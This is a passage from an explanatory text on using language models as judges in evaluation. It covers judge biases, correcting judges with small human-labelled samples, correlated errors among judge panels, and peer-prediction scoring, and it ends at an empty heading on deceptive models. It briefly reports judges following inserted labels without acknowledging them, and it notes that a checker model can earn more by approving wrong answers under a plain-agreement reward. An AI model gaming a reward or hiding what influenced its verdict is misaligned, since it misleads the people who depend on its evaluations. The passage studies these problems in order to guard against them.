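Suppose for one biography the judge gives grade 3 a probability of 0.3, grade 4 a probability of 0.6 and grade 5 a probability of 0.1. The expected score is 0.9 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 3.8. For another biography, the probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so the score is 4.4. A judge that printed only its most likely grade would give both a 4. If the company behind the judge doesn't reveal the probabilities, the evaluator can request the grade many times and average the results. Either way, the probabilities describe only how much the judge's reply might vary, so a judge may be almost certain to give an invented biography a 5.

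Model judges with plain prompts do not clearly beat older metrics. Ryan and colleagues gave two models the instructions that human annotators had received for five tasks. The models' Kendall correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.025, for predicting whether programmers would accept a suggested code edit, to 0.334, for chatbot helpfulness.

### Taking the reference away

Feng and colleagues tested how much their judges depended on a reference by removing it and grading 300 samples again. The appendix describing this test doesn't name the scores used for comparison, but the paper's main correlations are with human ratings. The Pearson correlations were:

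| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, plain prompt | 0.688 | 0.592 |
| DeepSeek, detailed rubric | 0.585 | 0.452 |
| DeepSeek, Tree-of-Writing | 0.748 | 0.714 |
| Gemini, plain prompt | 0.160 | 0.697 |
| Gemini, detailed rubric | 0.716 | 0.423 |
| Gemini, Tree-of-Writing | 0.723 | 0.749 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that plain and rubric-based judges get worse without a reference, while Tree-of-Writing performs about as well. Three of the four results for plain and rubric-based judges fit this, but the plain Gemini judge improved greatly without one. Its correlation also rose, to 0.730, when the researchers replaced the human reference with a text by DeepSeek-V3. This judge may have used the human references poorly, for instance by marking down every answer that differed from them.

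The correlations compare average scores for whole models, and the Kendall values from the same test are consistent with a ranking of only nine models. With nine models, a correlation of 0.592 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the smaller changes in the table could easily be due to chance. The experiment does not settle whether judges of creative writing need a reference. Removing the reference matters more for factual questions, because the judge then has to supply the correct answer itself.

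### Order, length and self-preference

An evaluator can test whether order affects a judge by showing it the same two answers twice, with their positions swapped the second time. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues ran this test on pairs of answers that one model had written to the same question, so that neither was likely to be much better. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, and most of the other verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Adding examples of good judgements to the prompt raised consistency to 77.5%. A more reliable remedy is to run both orders and record a win only when the verdicts match. This prevents position from deciding the result, but it doubles the number of judgements needed and turns many close comparisons into ties.

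To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made each answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose the padded version in about 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in about 9%. This bias seems to have mostly disappeared in newer judges. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements that found an effect of length below 0.011.

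Judges can still miss more obvious damage. Feng and colleagues altered 50 texts and graded them again with the judge that chose its own criteria. Deleting up to three paragraphs or sentences lowered the average grade of 6.82 by only 0.06. Turning the text into a poem, regardless of what the instructions had asked for, raised it by 0.82. Tree-of-Writing lowered its grades after every change, by 0.36 for the deletions and 0.62 for the poems.

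Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that favours its own answers may be right that they are better. Zheng and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with human votes on the same answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate about 25 points higher, but the researchers considered the data too limited for a firm conclusion. Evaluators often respond by choosing a judge from another company, which removes direct self-preference but not the mistakes that models share. Feng and colleagues found that judges from different developers correlated with one another at above 0.5, while two of them correlated very poorly with human experts.

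Labels shown with an answer can also affect the verdict. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which judges followed information inserted about an answer, such as a note on its author, without ever acknowledging it in their explanations. The *TrustJudge* prompt tells the judge to ignore the assistants' names, order and length. Deleting such labels is safer because the judge then cannot use them, although it may still recognise a model by its style.

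### Judges that approve too much

Many judges have trouble rejecting bad answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on each program, and the same models judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five of the models, and labels for a sixth already existed. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

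A judge can have high accuracy despite this weakness. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so 1,000 pieces would include 925 valid and 75 invalid ones. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid pieces and catches 25% of the invalid ones would classify 907 correctly, or 91%. A program that accepted every piece would score higher, at about 92.5%.

The bias also makes models look more alike than they are. By the human labels, 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback was valid, against 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus. With the same judge, the figures would be 93.2% and 95.0%, which reduces the gap from nearly nine points to less than two. Individual judges could also underestimate validity. For Qwen Coder Plus, one judge's estimate was 75.2%, when the true figure was 92.8%.

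Jain and colleagues first tried a majority vote of all fourteen judges. Its largest error on any of the six labelled models was 14.8 percentage points, partly because 9.7% of the judges' replies were missing or did not fit the required format. Repairing most of these replies reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges called it invalid reduced it further, to 2.8 points, but still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. The researchers also needed human labels to choose four as the best threshold. A statistical correction based on a small human-labelled sample reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

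Model judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a judge disagreed with human raters on 11.7% of answers, nearly all of which the humans accepted and the judge rejected. The judge accepted 62.1% of all answers, while the humans accepted 72.0%. Many of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the judge required. Lowering this judge's scores to correct for assumed leniency would have moved them further from the human ratings.

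### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge that lacks the botanist's birth date can assess a biography's style but can't check the date. Krumdick and colleagues studied this problem in *No Free Labels* (2025), using 1,200 answers labelled by people and a new set of finance questions. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of the paper, judges were poor at grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves. Giving the judges reference answers written by people greatly improved their agreement with human annotators and reduced their preference for their own answers.

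In an earlier experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 with a plain prompt misjudged answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 cases, even though it could solve such questions when asked directly. The errors fell to 6 when it worked out its own solution first, and to 3 when that solution was then supplied as a reference. Working out a solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. Otherwise, its wrong solution becomes the reference, and it will mark correct answers as wrong.

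Even with a correct reference, the judge's reliability depends on the type of answer. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the judge had to check whether a reply matched a short target answer, listed several correct items, or recognised an ambiguous question. It agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of the sampled replies. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), answers could also be incomplete, and a small Llama judge given the right answer matched the human label exactly on only 50.0% of 330 answers. Adding the question to the prompt raised this to 54.2%, and switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it to 68.7%. Counting "correct" and "incomplete" as one label brought all three versions to between 82% and 85%, so the better judge mainly helped to tell complete answers from incomplete ones.

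Long professional answers leave more room for disagreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. A model judge's grades differed substantially from those of the examining committee, which included experienced judges. Before relying on a model judge for work of this kind, an evaluator should compare its grades with those of specialists on the same task.

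### Noticing a change in meaning

Most tests of judges change something irrelevant, such as the order of two answers, and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge could pass all of them by giving every answer the same grade. Chen and colleagues therefore also changed the meaning of a claim slightly and checked whether the verdict changed.

Researchers asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. One model edited sentences to make them claim more, another checked the edits, and three people then decided whether each edited sentence really did claim more. Changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins" would make the claim both more certain and wider in scope, so the researchers kept these two kinds of edit separate. The judges gave graded scores, which the researchers converted into verdicts using their own cut-off.

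The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit affected only formatting, tone or the order of clauses. They changed it only 31.9% of the time when people agreed that the edit had changed the meaning. The rate was about 38% for edits that widened a claim, 26% for those that strengthened it, and lowest, at 21%, for those that removed a hedge such as "may". A judge like this could easily miss the difference between a biography that says the botanist "may have visited Java" and one that says she did.

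The 94.5% does not cover edits that made sentences longer. The researchers had to drop both types because the annotators could not agree on whether the additions changed the claim. Some of the padding had added claims, with phrases such as "as is well known". The 31.9% also leaves out any case where a judge lowered its score without crossing the cut-off.

Chen and colleagues argue that having several judges vote evens out random errors but does not necessarily make the judges more sensitive to meaning. An evaluator can instead test a judge in advance by deliberately making some outputs worse. Ryan and colleagues do this for their own system, AutoMetrics. They measure how often a score falls after a text gets worse and how little it changes after a harmless rewording. AutoMetrics generates criteria for model judges, adds existing metrics that suit the task, and uses fewer than 100 human ratings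 to select and weight them.

With Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics matched human ratings better than a plain judge on all five tasks. The Kendall correlation rose from 0.272 to 0.382 for product descriptions and from 0.025 to 0.145 for code edits. With GPT-4o-mini, it beat the plain judge on four tasks, but the correlation for travel plans fell from 0.199 to −0.034. That dataset had only 72 plans, and the results varied widely between runs.

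## Correcting a model judge with a small human-labelled sample

A developer who can't remove a judge's errors can still measure them and adjust the overall pass rate. This requires a calibration set, a small sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. For example, people could check 200 of a model's biographies, see how often the judge graded them wrongly, and use those error rates to correct the model's pass rate on thousands of others. The correction applies only to the overall pass rate, so it can't identify which of those other biographies the judge got wrong.

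### How far off a raw score is

Let θ be the true pass rate, meaning the share of a model's answers that people would pass. With "good" as the positive label, let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity, so that it passes a bad answer with probability 1 − q₀. The raw score is the share of all answers that the judge passes. On average it equals

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

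Suppose q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7 and half of a model's 1,000 answers are good. The judge passes 450 of the 500 good answers and 150 of the 500 bad ones, for a raw score of 60%. A model with a true pass rate of 20% would score 42%, and one with a true pass rate of 90% would score 84%. The judge's two kinds of error cancel out only at a true pass rate of 75%, so it overrates models below that rate and underrates models above it.

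Solving the equation for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ̂ = (raw score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges.

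Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. The judge in the earlier example, which accepted 96% of valid feedback and caught 25% of invalid feedback, has a J of 0.21, so a one-point error in its raw score becomes an error of almost five points after correction.

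The formula also treats the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or have a rule for settling disputes. The HealthBench physicians often disagreed, so they would need such a rule before the formula could be applied to their labels.

### The margin of error

The corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluator has judged a limited number of answers and has estimated the judge's error rates from a small sample. Lee and colleagues combine these uncertainties in one formula, where p is the raw score, n is the number of judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set:

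Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ̂)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ̂² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00275 and a 95% margin of about ±10 points. (The published interval also includes a small-sample adjustment, which barely changes this result.)

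Judging more answers reduces only the first term, which is about a quarter of the total. Even with unlimited judged answers, the margin would be ±8.9 points, because the evaluator would still be estimating the judge's specificity from only 100 bad answers. Doubling the human labels while keeping the same 1,000 judged answers would reduce the margin to ±8.1 points.

An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 60% ± 3 points, an interval that excludes the true rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

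However, 200 random human labels without any judge would give a margin of error of only ±6.9 points. The Rogan–Gladen estimate does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the pass rate directly. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which their estimate is more precise than one from the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can judge unlimited outputs, both must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the judge helps only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the conditions, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

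Calibration needs more human labels when failures are rare. If 5% of biographies contain a serious error, people must read about 2,000 to find 100 bad ones. The evaluator could collect bad biographies from elsewhere, but the judge might not make the same mistakes on those.

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a failure rate is below a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into the share of answers the judge would flag from a model exactly at the limit. If the limit is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of acceptable answers, that share is 30%. The evaluator must set a stricter cut-off to keep the chance of approving an unsafe model to about 5%. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 human labels, 25 of them for failures, the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of answers, which corresponds to a true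 failure rate of 19%. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would correspond to a true failure rate of 24%. The paper calls the loss of power from having to estimate those error rates the "Oracle Gap". A test on the 100 human labels alone would require an observed failure rate below 18%, so the judge helps very little here.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It starts with the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers, then adds the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate on the labelled ones. In the example, the judge passes 60% of the unlabelled answers and 60% of the 200 labelled ones, while people pass 50% of the labelled ones. The estimate is 60% + (50% − 60%) = 50%. PPI doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so it also works for grades from 1 to 10.

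A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge affects the result:

estimate = human rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

If the labelled sample happens to contain too many good answers, the judge will probably pass a larger share of it than of the unlabelled answers, and the second part of the formula will lower the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones.

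The formulas give these 95% margins for the example, always with 200 human labels:

| Method | 1,000 judged answers | Unlimited judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.3 | ±8.9 |
| PPI (λ = 1) | ±6.8 | ±6.0 |
| PPI++ (best λ) | ±5.7 | ±5.5 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is equivalent to setting λ to 1/J, which is 1.67 here, while the best value for 1,000 judged answers is 0.52. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) attributes Rogan–Gladen's instability with a poor judge to the weight 1/J. PPI++ instead sets λ near zero for such a judge and relies on the human labels.

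When judged answers are plentiful, the share of human labels that PPI++ saves is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. In the example, the correlation is 0.61, so the saving is about 37%, and 125 labels give about the same precision as 200 would without the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) extends this to comparisons of two systems on the same inputs, where the saving depends on how well the difference between the systems' automatic scores correlates with the difference between their human scores. A correlation of 0.3 would save only 9% of the labels. Even a metric that tends to prefer the worse output can save some labels, because the evaluator can give it a negative λ.

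PPI can correct for a biased judge only if the answers chosen for human labelling are an unbiased sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this with a student who tests a plain-writing setting for a chatbot. The setting shortens the replies, and the judge's scores show no benefit because they favour long replies. The student labels 15 random replies with the setting on and 15 with it off, without knowing which are which, then uses those labels to estimate the judge's errors and correct the result without changing the judge. If the student had labelled only replies with surprising verdicts, the correction would reflect the judge's errors on unusual cases.

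Arena-style sites may use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most earlier uses of PPI for evaluation assume that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier votes. The paper develops a version of PPI for rankings where the choice does depend on them.

Evaluators can also try to remove a known preference from the judge's scores, such as a preference for longer answers, but this may remove useful information. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested such a correction on Nectar, a dataset with seven answers per prompt. With the correction, the method recovered a smaller share of the two top-ranked answers (0.52, down from 0.58), because GPT-4's reference ranking also favoured longer answers. The correction also made results worse on SummEval, another dataset where people's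 quality scores rose with length.

### When the labelled answers come from elsewhere

Evaluators like to reuse labels because they are expensive. Suppose the calibration set comes from easier prompts, on which 75% of the answers were good, while the true rate on the new prompts is 50%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both sets. On the calibration set, its errors cancel out and it passes 75% of the answers, the same share as the human labellers. PPI therefore makes no correction, and the estimate for the new prompts stays at the judge's raw score of 60%. PPI++ with its usual choice of λ does worse, at about 66%, because it gives more weight to the human pass rate on the easier prompts.

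Rogan–Gladen still gives 50%, because it depends on how often the judge passes good answers and bad answers, not on how many of each are in the calibration sample. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the true pass rate was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration sample. Their estimate stayed unbiased, while the one used in PPI did not.

This advantage depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on the calibration set and the new prompts. If the new prompts produce longer answers, and the judge passes bad answers more often when they are long, its specificity will be lower than it was on the calibration set. Lee and colleagues propose estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers and combining the results. This method needs enough labels in each group, and it corrects only for differences the evaluator has thought of.

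### A comparison in the wrong order

When evaluators compare two models, they often measure the judge's errors on one model's answers and apply the same correction to both. Suppose model A has a true pass rate of 50% and model B has 55%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, perhaps because A's bad answers are more fluent.

| | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
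|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Raw score | 60% | 54% | −6 |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 50% | 55% | +5 |

A shared correction can't restore the right order. It subtracts the same number from both raw scores and divides both by the same J, so A's lead grows from 6 points to 6/0.6 = 10. With 1,000 judged answers per model and 100 labels of each kind from A, the margin of error on that 10-point lead would be about ±7, so the evaluator would confidently announce the wrong winner. Separate corrections give the right order on average, but they require twice as many labels, and the margin of error on B's 5-point lead would be about ±12.

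Fiedler found the same failure in real data. He used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose known answers let him check the judges, to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate. The estimates of its lead, with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
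| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma 3. PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma 3 ahead, but it greatly overstated the lead. With twice as many labels, its intervals were narrower and neither contained the true value.

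Fiedler recommends that evaluators measure J separately for each model and report the difference with a confidence interval. In the example with models A and B, J is 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. With 100 labels of each kind per model, the estimated difference would be about 0.20 ± 0.14, enough to show that a shared correction is unsafe. With 50 of each, the margin would be ±0.19, and the evaluator would miss the problem almost half the time.

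Sharing labels can be unsafe even when the difference in J is small. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded a tie. PPI++ with separate labels put it less than one point behind, with intervals that included the true difference. The check also requires people to label answers from every model, which removes much of the benefit of sharing. Fiedler suggests that an evaluator who has found a judge stable across a set of models can share labels in later tests of those models.

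### Using bounds on the judge's errors

The Rogan–Gladen correction treats the judge's estimated error rates as exact, but with few labels those estimates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) requires only that each error rate lie within a range. A program then searches for the pass rate and judge error rates that make all the human and judge labels most probable, while keeping the error rates within their ranges.

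Shen and colleagues calculate the ranges from the human labels, as 75% credible intervals, though they could also come from earlier experience with the judge. If the judge was right on 90 of 100 good answers and 70 of 100 bad ones, the intervals would be about 86% to 93% for sensitivity and 64% to 75% for specificity. Within these intervals, a raw score of 60% could correspond to any true pass rate from about 42% to 57%. The human labels then help to choose among these values.

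A 75% interval misses the true error rate about a quarter of the time, which can bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept this risk in return for less random variation. In their tests, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, so a typical error was at best about 5% smaller. A version with separate bounds for the judge's more and less confident answers reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. They are useful, but the method still needs labels, especially when the bounds themselves come from those labels.

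### How few labels a judge can save

Judges are least reliable on the models that developers most want to test, because a new model may be better than the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that raw scores can then reverse a whole ranking. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A answers the same 80 correctly plus 5 more, and model B answers them correctly plus 15 more. The judge marks only those extra correct answers wrong, so it gives A 95% and B 85%, when the true scores are 85% for A and 95% for B.

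Their main theorem limits how many human labels a correction can save. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is at most 0.5. Even the best possible correction then improves the estimate no more than doubling the number of human labels would, however many answers the judge grades. A developer who needs 1,000 labels without a judge will need at least 500 with one.

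Many judges won't save even that much. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge gets 100 verdicts wrong. If those errors are all false alarms, the judge flags 200 answers, including all 100 bad ones, and saves about 44% of the human labels. If they are all missed failures, it flags nothing and saves none. The judge's verdicts match the true labels 90% of the time in both cases, so an evaluator can't infer the saving from the agreement rate.

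The theorem applies to pass-or-fail scores, randomly sampled labels and unbiased methods, but not to methods that model how the judge's errors vary from prompt to prompt. For judges that give graded scores, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for PPI. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, pass-or-fail judging reached a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With a judge that reported probabilities, the factor also rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

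Dorner and colleagues describe some ways around the limit. The judge's task may be easier than the model's, or there may be enough data to train a specialised grader. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain from PPI rises from twofold to eightfold. Evaluators can also divide the prompts into groups and correct each group separately, but in the paper's experiments this rarely gave more than a twofold gain for leading models.

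Some later methods fall outside the theorem's assumptions. Shen and colleagues' method does so by accepting bias, though their reported gains are modest. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) instead uses information about individual comparisons. GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68.34% of chatbot comparisons, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict which comparisons they would agree on and used GPT-5.2's labels only for those. Training the classifier still requires human votes, and a new model may make the judge fail on comparisons where it used to be reliable.

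## Scoring models by how well their answers predict one another

All the corrections for a model judge's errors need some human labels. Other methods try to avoid them by comparing several models' answers to the same question. If three models give Leiden as the botanist's birthplace, that answer is probably right, as long as the models make mistakes independently. But recent measurements show that language models often make the same mistakes.

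### Voting and the Dawid–Skene model

The simplest way to combine several judges' verdicts is a majority vote. Suppose three judges grade biographies as good or bad, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of biographies and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the judges always err on the same biographies, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is no more reliable than one judge's.

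A vote also gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key. It starts with the majority verdicts as provisional labels and measures each judge's errors against them. It then recalculates how likely each answer is to be good, giving more weight to the judges that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

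It may seem surprising that agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Suppose half of the answers are good, and each judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones. Two independent judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a and b,

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Say judges A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so A is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. If A passes an answer that B and C reject, a majority vote rejects it, but these accuracies give it a 49% chance of being good.

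The square root also has a negative solution. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the program needs another rule to choose between the two. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses the Dawid–Skene model to find verdicts that are likely to be wrong, picks the solution that agrees with the majority vote. This works if most judges are right more often than wrong.

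The model's main assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true label of an answer is known, one judge's verdict gives no further information about another's. Suppose all three judges are 80% accurate, but C is a copy of B. B and C agree on every answer, and A agrees with each of them on 68%. The calculation then estimates that B and C are 100% accurate and A is only 68% accurate. The program would treat B and C's shared verdict as certain, although it is wrong on one answer in five.

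### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. In one dataset, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and because a mistake in the answer key can mark several models wrong for the same correct answer. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the strongest models for an evaluation panel may therefore make the panel's errors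 less independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct label. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation:

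effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs. The Dawid–Skene model did slightly worse than the majority vote here, at 70.7%, and slightly better on another dataset, at 89.5% against 88.7%.

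Choosing judges from different companies rather than the same one lowered the average error correlation between two judges only slightly, from about 0.44 to 0.39. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the overall average to 0.456. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which the annotators disagreed. However, the panel also had only about two effective votes on RewardBench, where each item has a fixed correct answer.

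Two other studies found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper argues that the models collectively know more than this, because at least one was right on 98.4% of questions. That is weak evidence, since at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of questions with four options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from events that nobody could predict, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

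Newer methods try to allow for shared errors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes one called CARE, which models the judges' biases and correlations without labels. Kohli reports that CARE reduces errors by up to 25%, but doubts that it can reduce them much further. This is because the errors of models from different companies are almost as correlated as those of models from the same company.

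### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Voting only works when answers match exactly, so it can't compare two biographies. Peer prediction can be extended to free text. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to pay people for honest opinions that nobody can check, such as product reviews. A reviewer earns more if their report helps to predict another reviewer's report. The original method required knowing in advance how likely each combination of reports was. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement for written reviews by using a language model to estimate the probabilities.

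Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, the target. It then reads another participant's answer, the source, and estimates the probability again. The source earns

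log Pr(target | source) − log Pr(target)

Suppose the target's answer states that the botanist collected orchids in Java. If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for this from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If the probability stays at 0.2, the source scores 0, and if it falls to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. The participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average as a source. Real answers are hundreds of words long and have tiny probabilities, but the score still depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

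A source that says only that the botanist studied plants would agree with every target, but it would earn nothing because the expert already expected that. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that plain agreement is a bad reward because a model that checks another's answers can earn more by approving a wrong answer than by rejecting it. In the paper's method, several checkers label the same answers as correct or incorrect. For each pair of checkers, a program counts the four combinations of labels in a two-by-two table and calculates its determinant, which is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. If two checkers both approve the same five answers out of ten and reject the rest, the determinant is 5 × 5 − 0 × 0 = 25. If one of them approves everything, it is 0. The reward is the product of the determinants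 from two batches of answers, so if both batches give the same table, the checkers earn 625 in the first case and nothing in the second. The paper reports that the method improved accuracy by over 10% compared with existing methods.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no participant can expect to score higher by lying if everyone else is honest. They also prove that no other stable pattern of behaviour gives participants a higher score than everyone being honest. Honesty here means reporting one's personal answer unchanged. One condition is that the participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they hold the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. The theorem doesn't show that the answers are true, because a participant can honestly report a false belief.

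Models trained on different texts are unlikely to share a prior. A second theorem allows priors to differ within limits, but it needs large pools of participants and experts. Suppose there are four possible answers, and that both the effect of one answer on the probability of another and the difference between priors are limited to a factor of 2.7. To be 95% sure that nobody could gain more than 0.1 by lying, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Free text has so many possible answers that the same formula gives more than a million. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the guarantee does not cover its results.

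### Weak experts and deceptive models

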